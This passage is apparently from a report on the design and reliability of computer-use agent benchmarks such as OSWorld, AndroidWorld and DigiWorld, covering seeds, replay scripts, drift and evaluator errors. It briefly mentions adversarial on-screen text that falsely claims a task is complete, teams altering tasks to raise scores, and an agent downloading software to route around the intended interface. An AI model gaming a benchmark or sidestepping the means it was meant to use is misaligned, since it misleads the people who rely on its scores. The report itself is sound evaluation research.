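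This work produces one fixed version of each task. Unlike a task generated from an AndroidWorld template, the bookkeeping task always has the same receipts and the same correct spreadsheet. To use new receipts, someone would have to make a new correct spreadsheet by hand or write code to generate it.

XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) presents a repaired version of the original benchmark. According to Epoch AI, OSWorld 2.0, released in June 2026, has 108 tasks that are much longer than the original ones.

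### Windows Agent Arena

Xie and colleagues chose Ubuntu for OSWorld because its open-source apps are easier to inspect and they could distribute a ready-made virtual machine without breaking a licence. However, Linux had only about 3% of the desktop market in 2023, compared with nearly 70% for Windows, according to figures they cite. They also adapted 43 tasks for Windows, which users must activate with their own licence. A GPT-4V agent succeeded on 4.88% of the tasks in Ubuntu and 2.55% in Windows, with a correlation of 0.7 between its results on the two systems. With so few successes, this is weak evidence that scores on one system predict scores on the other.

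*WINDOWS AGENTARENA* (Bonatti, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) is a larger Windows benchmark that builds on OSWorld's design and uses the same structure for its configuration files. Bonatti and colleagues adapted about two-thirds of its 154 tasks from OSWorld by changing file paths, translating Linux commands and correcting some of the setup steps and evaluators. They wrote the rest for Windows, including some for its Settings, Clock and Paint apps.

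In one adapted task, the agent must make VLC save its recordings to the desktop. The setup commands launch VLC and click once on the screen. After the agent finishes, a getter fetches VLC's settings file, and the evaluator checks whether the recording folder is the Windows desktop. VLC keeps this setting in a file on both operating systems, so only the path and a few technical details need to change between them.

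The shared snapshot was harder to adapt to Windows 11 because Microsoft's licence does not allow Bonatti and colleagues to distribute a prepared copy. Instead, each tester downloads a trial version and runs scripts that install and configure everything else. If Microsoft changed the trial version, two laboratories following the same instructions could end up with slightly different machines.

Bonatti and colleagues' main addition is faster testing, which they achieve by dividing the tasks among many virtual machines in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Each machine starts from the tester's stored copy of Windows, and the system combines the scores at the end. Running hundreds of tasks one after another can take a day or more, because a task often takes 10 to 20 steps and each step may take 10 to 30 seconds. Testers can't speed up the computer's clock, as they might in a physics simulation,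 because many processes in an operating system run independently.

With this setup, most versions of their own agent finished the benchmark in a median time of 6 to 22 minutes. Versions with a slower model for reading the screen took 38 to 82 minutes, partly because the machines had no graphics processors. The machines they mainly used cost $0.384 an hour in August 2024, so running 50 of them for 20 minutes would cost about $6.40, excluding charges for the AI model. OSWorld could already run several virtual machines on one computer, but an ordinary computer has enough memory for only a few. In July 2025, Xie and colleagues added support for Amazon's cloud service, which cut a full OSWorld run to less than an hour.

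The best version of Bonatti and colleagues' agent completed 19.5% of the tasks, compared with 74.5% for a person working without help. The human figure comes from one casual Windows user, who completed only 42.8% of the VLC tasks, so it is a rough guide to human performance.

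## What does varying the task add to repeating it?

Repeating a fixed task, as in OSWorld or Windows Agent Arena, shows how reliably an agent completes one version of it. Rawles and colleagues used AndroidWorld's random parameters to measure how much an agent's score depends on the details of the task it is given.

### The same agent with different details

AndroidWorld tested its best agent, which combined GPT-4 Turbo with the accessibility tree, on its 116 tasks with three different seeds. The agent scored 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2%. The lowest and highest scores differ by about eight tasks.

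Some seeds may have produced easier versions of the tasks, or the agent may have made different choices each time. To separate these explanations, Rawles and colleagues ran 20 trials of each of five tasks: adding an expense, editing a note, deleting a calendar event, deleting a file and counting sports activities. They compared runs that shared one set of parameters with runs that each had their own.

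The agent never added the expense or edited the note correctly when the parameters stayed the same, but it sometimes succeeded at each task when they varied. These were the only two statistically significant differences (p < 0.05). The parameters may also matter for the other three tasks, since 20 trials can easily miss a moderate effect. Results also differed between runs with identical parameters, which Rawles and colleagues attribute to randomness in the model.

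The explanation for the expense task is that Pro Expense shows its categories in a row that scrolls sideways, and the agent never scrolled to find the hidden ones. "Housing" and "Social" are visible from the start, but "Food" and "Other" are off the edge of the screen. In the note task, the agent must add text at the top, add it at the bottom or replace what is there, depending on the draw. Replacing text takes a long press, a selection and a deletion before any typing.

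If the fixed version of the expense task specifies "Food", the agent will fail all 20 repetitions and appear unable to record expenses. If it specifies "Housing", the same agent will look competent. More repetitions give a more precise success rate for the chosen version, but they don't measure how the agent performs on the others.

### Checks that hold for every draw

Random names and amounts are easy to generate, but Rawles and colleagues point out that it is harder to write an evaluator that stays valid for every random draw. A single stored answer, like the one for OSWorld's bookkeeping task, is not enough. For the note task, the evaluator has to compute the expected text from the starting text and the edit the seed selects.

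A task template can work for nearly every random draw of its parameters and still produce a faulty task on a rare one. When Favreau and colleagues tested their agent, a question about the total duration of one kind of sports activity became ambiguous with seed 72. A faulty fixed task is easier to spot because every competent agent fails it in the same way.

### When everyone uses the same seed

Rawles and colleagues recommend averaging scores over several seeds, but they used only seed 30 for their main results, to stay consistent with how earlier papers reported scores. If everyone reports results on the same seed, AndroidWorld becomes a static benchmark. Every agent gets the same phone numbers, notes and expenses, and developers can keep adjusting an agent until it passes that one version of each of the 116 tasks.

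Favreau and colleagues avoided this by separating development from testing. They improved their system over 27 rounds on seeds 30, 31 and 40 to 49, then froze it and tested it on seeds 71, 72 and 73, which they had declared in advance. The system completed seven of the 116 tasks in only one or two of the three test runs, an inconsistency that a single run could not have shown.

New seeds don't change every task, though. Favreau and colleagues counted only 92 of the tasks in their test as having fresh versions. A task such as switching off Bluetooth has no names or amounts to redraw. New seeds also leave the templates unchanged, and the developers had worked with all 116 of them. A few of their improvements took effect only when an instruction contained certain wording. To check that the improvements were not specific to AndroidWorld, they ran the system on the phone version of MiniWoB++,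 which they had not used during development. The system's success rate there rose by 7.1 percentage points.

### A script that never looks at the screen

An agent that depends completely on fixed details would not need to look at the screen. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Pierluca D'Oro and colleagues at Meta built such an agent to see how well it would score. For each task, they saved the clicks, taps and keystrokes from a successful run by a leading AI model. A script of about one megabyte then repeated them in the same order without taking any screenshots.

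| | OSWorld | MobileWorld (96 tasks) | DigiWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 70.6% | 32.7% | 45.7% |
| Replay script | 71.1% | 41.5% | 6.9% |

The source model was Claude Opus 4.6 for OSWorld and DigiWorld, and Gemini 3 Pro for MobileWorld. The MobileWorld figures cover fewer than half of its 201 tasks. D'Oro and colleagues left out tasks that needed outside services they couldn't access, tasks whose servers were unstable on their machines, and eight shopping tasks with a broken check. DigiWorld, their own benchmark, changes the stored data, the apps' appearance and the starting screen as well as the task details.

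The script leads by about two tasks on OSWorld, which is best treated as a tie, and by about eight on MobileWorld. On DigiWorld, it scored roughly 85% lower than its source model.

### Why a copy can beat the original

The script stores only a successful attempt, so it avoids the failures of a model that completes the task only some of the time.

Suppose a model has probability p of completing a task in one attempt, and someone records k independent attempts. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of recording at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If the task always starts from the same state, and the same actions always get the same responses, then repeating a successful recording must succeed again. For a benchmark of N tasks, where task i has success probability pᵢ, this gives

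expected replay score = (1/N) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k].

The right-hand side is pass@k, the expected share of tasks that a model completes at least once in k attempts. Researchers introduced it for models that write code, where a programmer can test several candidate programs and keep one that works. It is less suitable for an agent that operates a phone, because the agent may already have sent a message to the wrong person during a failed attempt.

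For example, if the model has a 90% chance of completing each task in one half of a benchmark and a 30% chance for each task in the other, its expected score from single attempts is 60%. With three recorded attempts per task, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9% in the easier half and 1 − 0.7³ = 65.7% in the harder half, so the script's expected score is about 83%. With ten recorded attempts per task, the script's expected score would be nearly 99%, although the model would be no better at using a computer.

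As k grows, the script's expected score approaches 100% if the model has some chance of completing each task. The script can't complete tasks that the model never completes, so if the model had no chance on a fifth of the tasks, the script could never score more than 80%. D'Oro and colleagues do not give the number of recorded attempts behind their results, so readers can't check the scores in the table against the formula.

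Both of the formula's assumptions are only approximately true of real software. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) repeatedly restored OSWorld snapshots to try different actions from the same screen. It describes this as deterministic on most tasks, with a few exceptions where the task used the internet and content such as search results could change. A script can also fail because it clicks before a window has finished opening. Since the replay script still scored 71.1%, these problems can't have greatly affected most of OSWorld's tasks.

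D'Oro and colleagues did not try the script on AndroidWorld. The script would probably do well there too if the seed stayed the same. With a new seed, a recording of the text message task would enter the old phone number and fail, but a recording of someone switching off Bluetooth might still work.

### What the replay result says about ordinary scores

The experiment shows that an agent can get a high score on OSWorld without reading the screen, if it already has the right list of actions. Checking only the end state does not distinguish this agent from one that worked out the solution. Recorded solutions could end up in a model's training data. D'Oro and colleagues warn that a better score on a static benchmark may therefore reflect better memory rather than greater skill.

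The experiment shows that knowing the right sequence of actions is enough to pass, but not that ordinary agents earn their scores this way. The script needed a capable model to find each solution first, and the evaluator's verdicts to identify which recordings to keep. D'Oro and colleagues go beyond this evidence when they say it confirms that static benchmarks largely measure whether the right sequence is known.

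A direct test for memorisation would compare the same agent's scores on the original tasks and on altered versions of equal difficulty. Claude's scores of 70.6% on OSWorld and 45.7% on DigiWorld don't provide this comparison, because OSWorld uses desktop software and DigiWorld uses phone apps with different tasks.

Reusing old solutions can also be a useful skill. *EchoPath* (2026) describes a system that saves successful procedures for recurring tasks. Before each stored click, it looks for the matching button in the current screenshot and hands control back to an AI model if it can't find one. This could save a lot of time for someone who files the same report every month. A test with varied screens would penalise a system that repeats stored steps without checking the screen, but could still reward one that adapts them correctly.

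### Five principles for designing an environment

D'Oro and colleagues propose five principles for benchmarks, which they call PRISM after the initials:

- **Privileged verification:** as far as possible, the evaluator checks the environment's internal records instead of judging from the screen.
- **Realistic environments:** the apps look and behave like real ones and are similarly complex.
- **Integrity-checked configurations:** software confirms in advance that every configuration is possible, consistent and not already complete.
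- **Sandboxed execution:** the environment needs no outside service, and testers can reset it exactly.
- **Multifactorial variability:** several aspects of the environment can change independently.

They rated ten existing benchmarks and found that none fully met all five criteria. AndroidWorld and OSWorld received full marks for verification, realism and sandboxing, but only partial marks for integrity, because they prepare each task but don't systematically check every configuration. AndroidWorld received partial marks for variability because its seeds change only the details of the task, and OSWorld received no marks for variability.

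These ratings come from the developers of a competing benchmark, and some look too generous. D'Oro and colleagues rate OSWorld as not relying on live internet access, although some of its tasks use live websites. They also describe MobileWorld as completely isolated from outside dependencies, but they had to leave out 40 of its tasks that required external services.

### How DigiWorld varies its tasks

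DigiWorld has 15 purpose-built Android apps, which imitate common services such as banking, email and food delivery. Its 387 task templates include 83 that combine several steps or tasks. Each run uses a configuration with four parts that can change separately:

- the task details, such as whether to send $50 or $200
- the data profile, meaning the contents of the app's database, which might include 3 contacts or 50
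- the theme, such as light or dark mode
- the starting screen, which could be the app's home page or its settings

Each app has about ten data profiles, ten themes and ten starting screens. Together with the task details, these produce more than 3.2 million configurations, or over 8,000 for each template. That is too many to check by hand, and combining the parts at random would create some tasks that make no sense.

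For example, a task might tell the agent to transfer $200 from an account that holds only $150. Even a perfect agent would fail, and the result would look like a lack of skill. To prevent this, DigiWorld's feasibility check compares the amount in the instruction with the balance in each data profile and allows only profiles with enough money. Other rules require a minimum number of records or leave room for a new one. A task that adds a saved address may need a profile with fewer than three addresses.

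The coherence check makes sure that data added for a task fits the data already there. If a smart home task needs a room, DigiWorld takes one from that profile's database instead of inserting a fixed name that may not match any room there. It can also date an added record in the middle of the existing ones, so that the new record doesn't always appear at the top of the list.

DigiWorld's triviality check runs the evaluator before the agent acts and excludes any profile where the task already passes. Without this check, an agent could get credit for adding a contact who was already in the address book.

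All three checks run before any agent takes the test, but they catch only the problems their rules cover. DigiWorld can work out some conditions automatically, such as needing at least one room when a template mentions a room. It could still miss a condition that neither the developers nor the templates specify.

### How much each kind of variation matters

D'Oro and colleagues measured the effect of each part by comparing pairs of configurations that differed only in that part. For example, two configurations might have the same task details, stored data and starting screen but different themes. They averaged the size of the change in success rate, ignoring whether it went up or down. The table gives the results for Claude in percentage points.

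| What changed | Average across apps | Least affected app | Most affected app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task details | 18.6 | 8.3 | 34.6 |
| Data profile | 17.1 | 7.3 | 30.0 |
| Theme | 16.1 | 5.1 | 30.8 |
| Starting screen | 14.4 | 6.1 | 24.6 |

No single part clearly matters most, and the apps differ from one another more than the four averages do. D'Oro and colleagues conclude that a benchmark varying only one part would miss much of the instability in an agent's performance.

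The figures probably overstate the effects, because chance also makes success rates differ. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success on each of two configurations and makes three attempts at each. Its measured success rates will differ by about 31 percentage points on average, even though the configurations are equally hard. Averaging the sizes of the differences does not cancel this noise, because every difference counts as positive.

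D'Oro and colleagues acknowledge the problem in an appendix. With three attempts per configuration, success rates within a template had a standard deviation of about 19 points. They estimate that only about 5 points would remain after removing the effect of chance. More attempts could reveal smaller effects, but the present evidence suggests that the environment's effects are modest on average for leading models.

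The script's drop on DigiWorld is much too large to be noise. It still completed a few simple navigation tasks, such as logging out or opening the contacts list, where the right button stays in the same place in every configuration. It failed nearly all the tasks that depended on the stored data, such as searching or filtering. Varying the environment therefore seems to defeat blind replay but affect models that read the screen much less.

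### OpenApps

In *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) had already tested how agents respond to changes in appearance and content. They wrote six small browser-based apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a map. Each copy needs less than 10 MB of memory and no emulator, so researchers can run many at once on an ordinary computer.

The evaluator can also be stricter than those in AndroidWorld and OSWorld. Ullrich and colleagues control all the apps' data, so they can compare the complete final state with the intended one. An agent that adds the right calendar event but also deletes another one fails.

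Seven agents attempted 15 simple tasks, such as adding "buy milk" to a to-do list, in more than 10,000 runs. The apps came in a default version and seven variants, which had a dark theme, a black-and-white theme, a hard-to-read font, German text, long descriptions, misleading descriptions or adversarial text, such as a banner stating that the task was complete.

Success rates changed most for the weaker agents. Kimi-VL's average ranged from 4% to 63% on tasks it completed in at least one version. UI-TARS, which works only from screenshots, completed 41% of the tasks in the default version and 5% with the dark theme. The stronger agents were much steadier overall. GPT-4o stayed between 78% and 84%, and Claude 4 Sonnet between 69% and 82%.

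The average success rate can stay steady even when success rates on individual tasks change. GPT-4o's success rate at forwarding a message ranged from 0% to 43%, depending on the version of the task. GPT-4o attempted each version only a few times, so part of that range may be due to chance.

Some of the eight versions are also harsher than what most users would encounter. In a smaller experiment, Ullrich and colleagues asked agents to add items to a to-do list in apps with popular fonts, colours and languages. GPT-4o succeeded every time in all ten versions when it had the accessibility tree and never when it didn't, so access to the tree mattered far more than the design of the app. UI-TARS succeeded every time in nine versions, but only a third of the time in the one that used Roboto, a common font.

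Changing one thing at a time can also mislead, because the effect of one change may depend on another. At a screen resolution of 1920 by 1080, UI-TARS completed 69% of tasks in the default version and only 6% with the dark theme. At 1280 by 720, it completed 63% in the default version and 61% with the dark theme, so testing at only one resolution would give an incomplete picture of how the theme affects the agent. DigiWorld can detect such interactions more systematically because it combines its four kinds of variation, though it does not vary the resolution.

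OpenApps has simpler apps and tasks than DigiWorld, and D'Oro and colleagues point out that OpenApps has no automated check for impossible or inconsistent configurations. The missing check matters less when a researcher chooses eight versions than when software generates millions.

### Variation that a new seed leaves out

*Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can do the same task in a different app, which neither AndroidWorld's seeds nor DigiWorld's themes show. It adds 41 apps to 11 that AndroidWorld already uses. The instruction, parameters and success condition stay the same, but each combination of task and app has its own evaluator. For instance, an agent might have to set an alarm for 6:00 PM in several clock apps, each with its own layout and way of storing alarms.

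Eleven agents averaged 38.7% on the original apps and 27.3% on the new ones. In the five app categories that Tran and colleagues examined most closely, the gap was between 15 and 19 points in each of three runs with different seeds, so changing the seed would not have revealed the problem.

The drop was almost the same for tasks taken from AndroidWorld (13.3 points) and for newly written ones (13.8 points), so it probably wasn't mainly due to developers having trained or adjusted their agents on AndroidWorld's tasks. The agents may have been more familiar with the original apps, or the new apps may be harder to use. Tran and colleagues confirmed that a person could complete every task in every app, but this doesn't show that the apps are equally difficult.

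Temporary disturbances are another kind of variation, and they can reveal differences between agents that a fixed test misses. *RealGUINoise* (2026) reports that mobile agents with identical scores on undisturbed screens got sharply different results when the researchers added such disturbances to the interface.

*AndroidReality* (2026) keeps AndroidWorld's tasks and evaluators but adds one disturbance to each task. The disturbance is the same for every model, which makes the comparison fairer. But because it never changes, developers could adjust an agent to it, just as they could to a single seed.

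*Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) argues that such tests mostly use artificial or short-lived changes and so leave out the lasting differences between people's phones. It proposes comparing the same task across apps that contain different users' personal records. DigiWorld's data profiles provide a similar kind of variation, but with invented data.

### The cost of testing many versions

Running every DigiWorld configuration once would take more than 3.2 million runs per model. D'Oro and colleagues argue that a random sample can estimate the average, so nobody needs to run them all. They give the example of 20 runs for each of the 387 templates, or 7,740 runs per model, which would take a few hours with many emulators running in parallel.

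They also argue that the savings from a cheaper test may not be worth it. Running one configuration 20 times gives a precise estimate for that configuration, but users want to know how the agent will perform across the conditions they may encounter. If the fixed version of the expense task specifies the category "Food" and the agent can't find it, the extra runs only confirm that failure. Spreading the same 20 runs over different expenses would cost no more and would show that the agent can record some of them.

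The cost may still be high. The first version of Favreau and colleagues' system cost about $1.32 in model fees per AndroidWorld task. At that price, 7,740 runs would cost about $10,000, compared with roughly $150 for one run of each AndroidWorld task. The cost on DigiWorld would depend on the model and task length, but a small research group could probably afford several AndroidWorld seeds more easily than the full DigiWorld sample.

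When the number of runs is limited, running each sampled configuration once covers the most configurations and is usually the best way to estimate average performance. But if the agent fails one, a single run can't show whether that configuration is hard or the agent was unlucky. To find out, researchers have to repeat at least some configurations, which leaves fewer runs for new ones.

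## Why do controlled benchmarks still drift and mis-score?

A benchmark drifts when its tasks become easier, harder or impossible over time, and it mis-scores when the evaluator's score doesn't match what the agent achieved. OSWorld has had both problems, although every run starts from the same snapshot. Its developers at the University of Hong Kong's XLANG Lab spent 400 hours checking the tasks before the release in April 2024 and hundreds more on maintenance afterwards. Even so, they had collected about 300 fault reports by July 2025, many from companies using the benchmark, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, ByteDance and Moonshot AI.

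### Websites that change or block the agent

The snapshot fixes the version of Chrome but not the websites it opens. One task depended on speedtest.net's option to export results as a CSV file. The site later removed that option, so agents tested before and after the change faced different tasks.

Some website changes leave a task possible but break the check that scores it. For example, Apple changed the URL parameters of its product comparison page, and Rentalcars.com began loading parts of its pages only when needed.

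Other sites block agents entirely. Google's search engine and several shopping sites rejected them as robots or showed CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from software. Budget.com had no CAPTCHA at first but later added one. Blocking can also depend on the network. Connections to the games store Steam timed out, and NBA.com restricted access by location, so two laboratories in different places could get different scores for the same agent. Xie and colleagues now explain how to route traffic through a proxy, an intermediate server, for testers who would otherwise lose points because websites identify the agent as a bot.

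Booking tasks can expire even if the website stays the same, because dates pass and venues close or fill up. AndroidWorld's fixed clock avoids this problem, but only because its apps keep their data on the phone. A live booking site uses the real date, whatever the virtual machine's clock shows.

### Setup commands that run too early

Timing inside the virtual machine caused other faults. In the task that asks the agent to insert a picture "where my cursor is located", the setup commands open a document in LibreOffice Writer, then press the down arrow eight times, a hundredth of a second apart, to move the cursor from the first line to the ninth. If Writer is still loading, the keystrokes have no effect and the cursor stays on the first line. An agent that then inserts the picture at the cursor has followed the instruction, but the evaluator will treat the picture as misplaced.

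Whether the keystrokes come too early depends on the computer's speed. XLANG Lab says scores therefore rise and fall with the machine's performance, which it calls seemingly absurd. On Amazon's cloud service, LibreOffice could take a minute to open the first time, because the service copied parts of the disk image only when a program tried to read them.

The team made the command that opens a file wait until the file is open before the next command runs. They also halved the disk image from 50 to 25 gigabytes and adjusted the pauses between actions for different types of cloud machine. Adjusting a pause is less reliable than making the command wait, because a slower machine could still take longer than the pause.

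Two other faults came from resources the designers had assumed would be available. Missing fonts changed the formatting of documents and slides, so the team installed the full set. The files for setting up and checking tasks were on Google Drive, which temporarily blocked all downloads when demand was too high, so the team moved them to Hugging Face.

### Vague instructions and unexpected solutions

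Many reports concerned ambiguous instructions rather than the environment. An instruction to make a background purple doesn't specify which purple, and an instruction to fill all the blank cells may mean the whole sheet or only the table. Another task asks the agent to switch off Bluetooth on a machine where Bluetooth is unavailable. An agent could reasonably report success, since Bluetooth is off, or declare the task infeasible, since there is nothing to switch off.

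In other tasks, the request was clear but the annotators had not thought of every way to fulfil it. An agent asked to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document can also double-space the empty line between them or leave it unchanged. An agent asked to join two CSV files can keep or remove the second file's header row. The evaluators rejected some of these valid results because they differed from the stored answer.

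Tasks labelled impossible were especially prone to mis-scoring. The annotators had marked a request to customise the background of VS Code as infeasible because the editor has no adequate built-in option, but an agent can do it by installing an extension. That agent would have scored 0, while one that gave up would have scored 1. The label "impossible" is correct only if the agent can't do the task with any tool it can reach, including those on the internet, so the label becomes riskier as agents get better at finding workarounds.

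### Repairing about 300 faults

A team of about ten people spent roughly two months checking the reports and repairing the tasks. They called the result OSWorld-Verified.

For web tasks, the team rewrote many checks to use the page's address instead of its underlying code, which changes more often. They replaced some heavily protected sites with similar ones, such as the ticket seller SeatGeek with Ticketek. They also extended booking periods from four months to more than eight and replaced one unavailable reservation location. These repairs keep the tasks possible but also change them, since a new website may be easier or harder to use than the old one.

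When a task had several valid results, the team mostly added more correct answers or loosened the comparison. Spreadsheet checks now ignore formatting that doesn't affect the content, such as a dollar sign in a currency column, and colour checks accept a range of shades. If an instruction was too vague for these fixes to work, the team reworded it, for example by adding that the agent must use only GIMP's built-in features.

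XLANG Lab concluded that reliable scoring takes more human work than it had expected, and that even everyday tasks have more solutions than a designer can foresee. If it built the benchmark again, it would monitor tasks continuously, budget more for maintenance and replace more live websites with simulated ones. It had already started building simulated pages for some of the affected tasks.

### Private repairs and central testing

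The reports came from few institutions, which XLANG Lab blames on the way people use benchmarks. Each team runs its own copy, so a team that finds a fault can fix it there and gains nothing by reporting it. The lab says some teams even modify tasks to get higher scores. Over time, each team ends up with a different version of the test.

The same thing has happened with AndroidWorld, whose apps need no live websites. Wang and colleagues judged 13 of its 116 tasks to be flawed, and *ScopeAct* corrected the evaluator for five. Only two tasks are on both lists. In one, the agent must copy expenses from a note into Pro Expense. The setup code adds the word "Reimbursable" to each entry in the note, but the evaluator checks for entries without it, so an agent that copies the text faithfully fails. In the other, the agent must save a merged note under a given name, but Markor automatically adds ".md"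 to the name, so the evaluator rejects the file.

The two teams also dealt with the faults differently. *ScopeAct* kept all the tasks and accepted additional end states, which can only turn failures into successes. Wang and colleagues reported a second score that left out all 13 tasks, raising their agent's result from 76.7% to 84.5%.

Their list is debatable because it mixes tasks that have faulty checks with tasks that are only tedious. One task asks for the total length of a playlist, which requires the agent to open every track. Wang and colleagues argue that such tasks inevitably exceed the step limit. However, the percentages imply that their own agent completed two of the 13, and five systems on the public leaderboard are reported to have passed every AndroidWorld task. It can be hard to distinguish removing a broken task from removing a difficult one that the researchers' own agent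 keeps failing.

XLANG Lab set up a leaderboard of verified results to give everyone the same test. Developers meet with the maintainers and hand over their agent's code, and the maintainers run it on Amazon's cloud service, with up to 50 virtual machines at once. Developers must let the maintainers publish the code and supply a report on how the agent works, but they can keep the underlying model private. The maintainers also publish records of the runs.

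Central testing gives every agent the same machines, network and version of the tasks. But it doesn't correct a faulty evaluator, which will reject the same valid solution from every agent. Verified scores also don't always come from runs by the maintainers, because an institution they trust can submit its own monitoring data and records instead.

### Epoch AI's audit

Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld after the July 2025 repairs. One author inspected and categorised all 361 tasks, and the other gave a second opinion on a random sample. Most percentages in the review count only the classifications both authors agreed on.

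The reviewers found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks, or roughly 36. In some, the expected answer was wrong. For example, the stored answer to a task about a table of prices was 24.93, but the reviewers calculated 25.27. In other tasks, the evaluator required something the user hadn't asked for. One user wants to see rental cars at Boston's airport from the 10th to the 11th of next month, and the evaluator also requires pickup and return at noon. Some checks were too lax. When a user asks to zoom out "a little bit" from a spreadsheet at 260%, the evaluator accepts any lower zoom level, including an unreadable 10%.

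A few tasks had no sound interpretation. One refers to an "IMDB Top 30 list" that the reviewers couldn't identify. In another, the user asks for advice about a browser that keeps opening the wrong site, but the evaluator checks whether the agent changed the settings.

Whether an instruction is difficult or faulty depends partly on the reader. One task asks the agent to align "the first textbox" on three slides, which could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it. On two of the slides, the box also belongs to a group. One reviewer considered the task fatally ambiguous, while the other guessed the intended meaning correctly. The reviewers noticed that whoever was more familiar with a type of work was less likely to find its instructions ambiguous. Interpreting vague instructions is a useful skill because real users give them too, but an agent can lack that skill and still operate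 the software well.

About 10% of the tasks relied on live data from the internet. The most fragile example is a task to find the cheapest hotel in New York for next weekend. Its evaluator looks for elements at exact positions in TripAdvisor's website code, so a redesign would make the task impossible to pass.

This count and the developers' account of the faults contradict the full marks for sandboxing that *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* gives OSWorld. The paper's middle grade, for benchmarks that are mostly isolated but have some external dependencies, fits OSWorld better.

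### Tasks that need little clicking

Epoch AI also questioned what a correct verdict measures. About 15% of the tasks need only a terminal. Some were designed that way, such as one in which a user asks how to force a frozen program to close from the command line.

In another 30%, the agent can replace much of the intended clicking with commands and short Python programs. In one task, the user wants every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet filled with the value of the cell above. A person would do this in LibreOffice, but an agent can find out which file is open and edit it with a few lines of code, and either method passes.

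Agents with tools for running code score considerably higher on the official leaderboard than those that only use the screen. Removing the tools doesn't necessarily prevent this shortcut. The reviewers saw Claude Sonnet 4, which had no such tool, download spreadsheet-editing software during a task, though they didn't measure how often this happens.

An OSWorld score can mislead someone who takes it as evidence that an agent can use any program through its windows and menus. Nearly half the tasks provide little or no evidence of that, and an agent could improve on them by getting better at writing code. A user who only wants a finished spreadsheet may not care how the agent edited it, and writing code may even be the more reliable method.

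### Changing the test but keeping its name

Epoch AI objects most strongly to the updates themselves. The developers had changed about another 10% of the task instructions since the July 2025 release. Most benchmarks that don't depend on live data stay fixed after publication so that scores from different years are comparable. If the developers repair 18 of the 361 tasks and an unchanged agent now passes them, its score rises by five percentage points.

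XLANG Lab chose to upgrade the benchmark in place because the old faults made its scores less informative. To keep the new scores as close as possible to the old ones, it preferred to change evaluators rather than tasks. But a more accurate evaluator also changes the scores. The lab partly accepts this, since it asks users of the latest version to compare their results with others from that version.

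XLANG Lab says its July update mainly revised the evaluators and adjusted instructions only when absolutely necessary, whereas Epoch AI says the update changed most of the instructions. The versions are also hard to tell apart by name, because many people still write "OSWorld" when they mean OSWorld-Verified, and the later changes have no separate name.

If the developers had left known errors in place, the scores would have stayed comparable but would partly have measured those errors. If they had given every change a version number, they could have repaired the tasks while showing which scores were no longer comparable. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) recommends this, with a single version number covering the tasks, the environment and the evaluators.

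### How often is a failure verdict wrong?

Dong and colleagues counted faulty scores, rather than faulty tasks as Epoch AI did. They examined 150 published runs that had received a score of zero. The runs came from five benchmarks: OSWorld-Verified; WebArena and VisualWebArena, which use self-hosted websites; WorkArena, which uses the business software ServiceNow; and AssistantBench, which asks questions about the open web.

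Each run was sorted into one of four categories. In a genuine failure, the agent didn't complete the task. In an evaluator error, the agent completed the task but the evaluator rejected the result. A task was broken if it was infeasible or out of date, or if the environment prevented the agent from finishing. The remaining runs were unclear from the published evidence.

Two AI models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, independently reviewed the reasoning, actions and screenshots from every run. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs without seeing the models' answers: all 74 on which the models had disagreed about the verdict or the type of failure, and a sample of 30 on which they had agreed. The final answers for these 104 runs came from the human reviewers, by majority vote where the two groups differed. For the other 46, the models' shared answer was used.

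| Benchmark | Failed runs reviewed | Evaluator errors | Broken tasks | Share of verdicts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% |

Overall, 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%), 10.7% because of evaluator errors and 4.7% because of broken tasks (figures are rounded). Another 3.3% were unclear.

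The causes resemble those XLANG Lab reported. The OSWorld evaluators rejected valid alternative solutions, even though these runs used the repaired version. One OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery. On WebArena, an agent correctly listed five book recommendations but failed because the evaluator compared text too strictly. On AssistantBench, tasks broke because of CAPTCHAs and search engines that no longer worked.

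The samples are too small to rank the benchmarks by reliability. WorkArena had no detected errors, but if 5% of its failure verdicts were wrong, a random sample of 24 would still include none of them about 29% of the time.

The total also depends on who judges the runs and what evidence they see. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, Claude considered 7.7% of the verdicts wrong, while one of the human groups considered 20.2% wrong. The two human groups agreed with each other on about 86% of these runs, which were chosen to include the hardest cases. The two models found 14 and 10 evaluator errors with screenshots but only 8 and 6 without them, so an audit based on text logs alone would have made the benchmarks look more accurate than they are.

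### Why failures alone can't give the overall error rate

Dong and colleagues reviewed only failures, so the 15.3% figure is not an error rate for all verdicts, and they acknowledge that their audit provides no estimate for successes. Evaluators can also pass runs that should have failed. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes such cases in coding benchmarks that experts had already reviewed.

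Let f be the share of runs that the evaluator fails, a the share of those failure verdicts that are wrong, and b the share of success verdicts that are wrong. Then

overall error rate = f × a + (1 − f) × b.

The audit estimates the share of failure verdicts that are wrong, and the benchmark score gives the failure rate, but the share of success verdicts that are wrong is unknown. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks and fails 40, and 15% of the failure verdicts, or six, are wrong. If every success is genuine, the overall error rate is 6%. If a tenth of the successes are undeserved, there are six more errors and the rate is 12%. The audit of failures would give the same result in both cases, so it can't show whether the agent's score is too low or too high.

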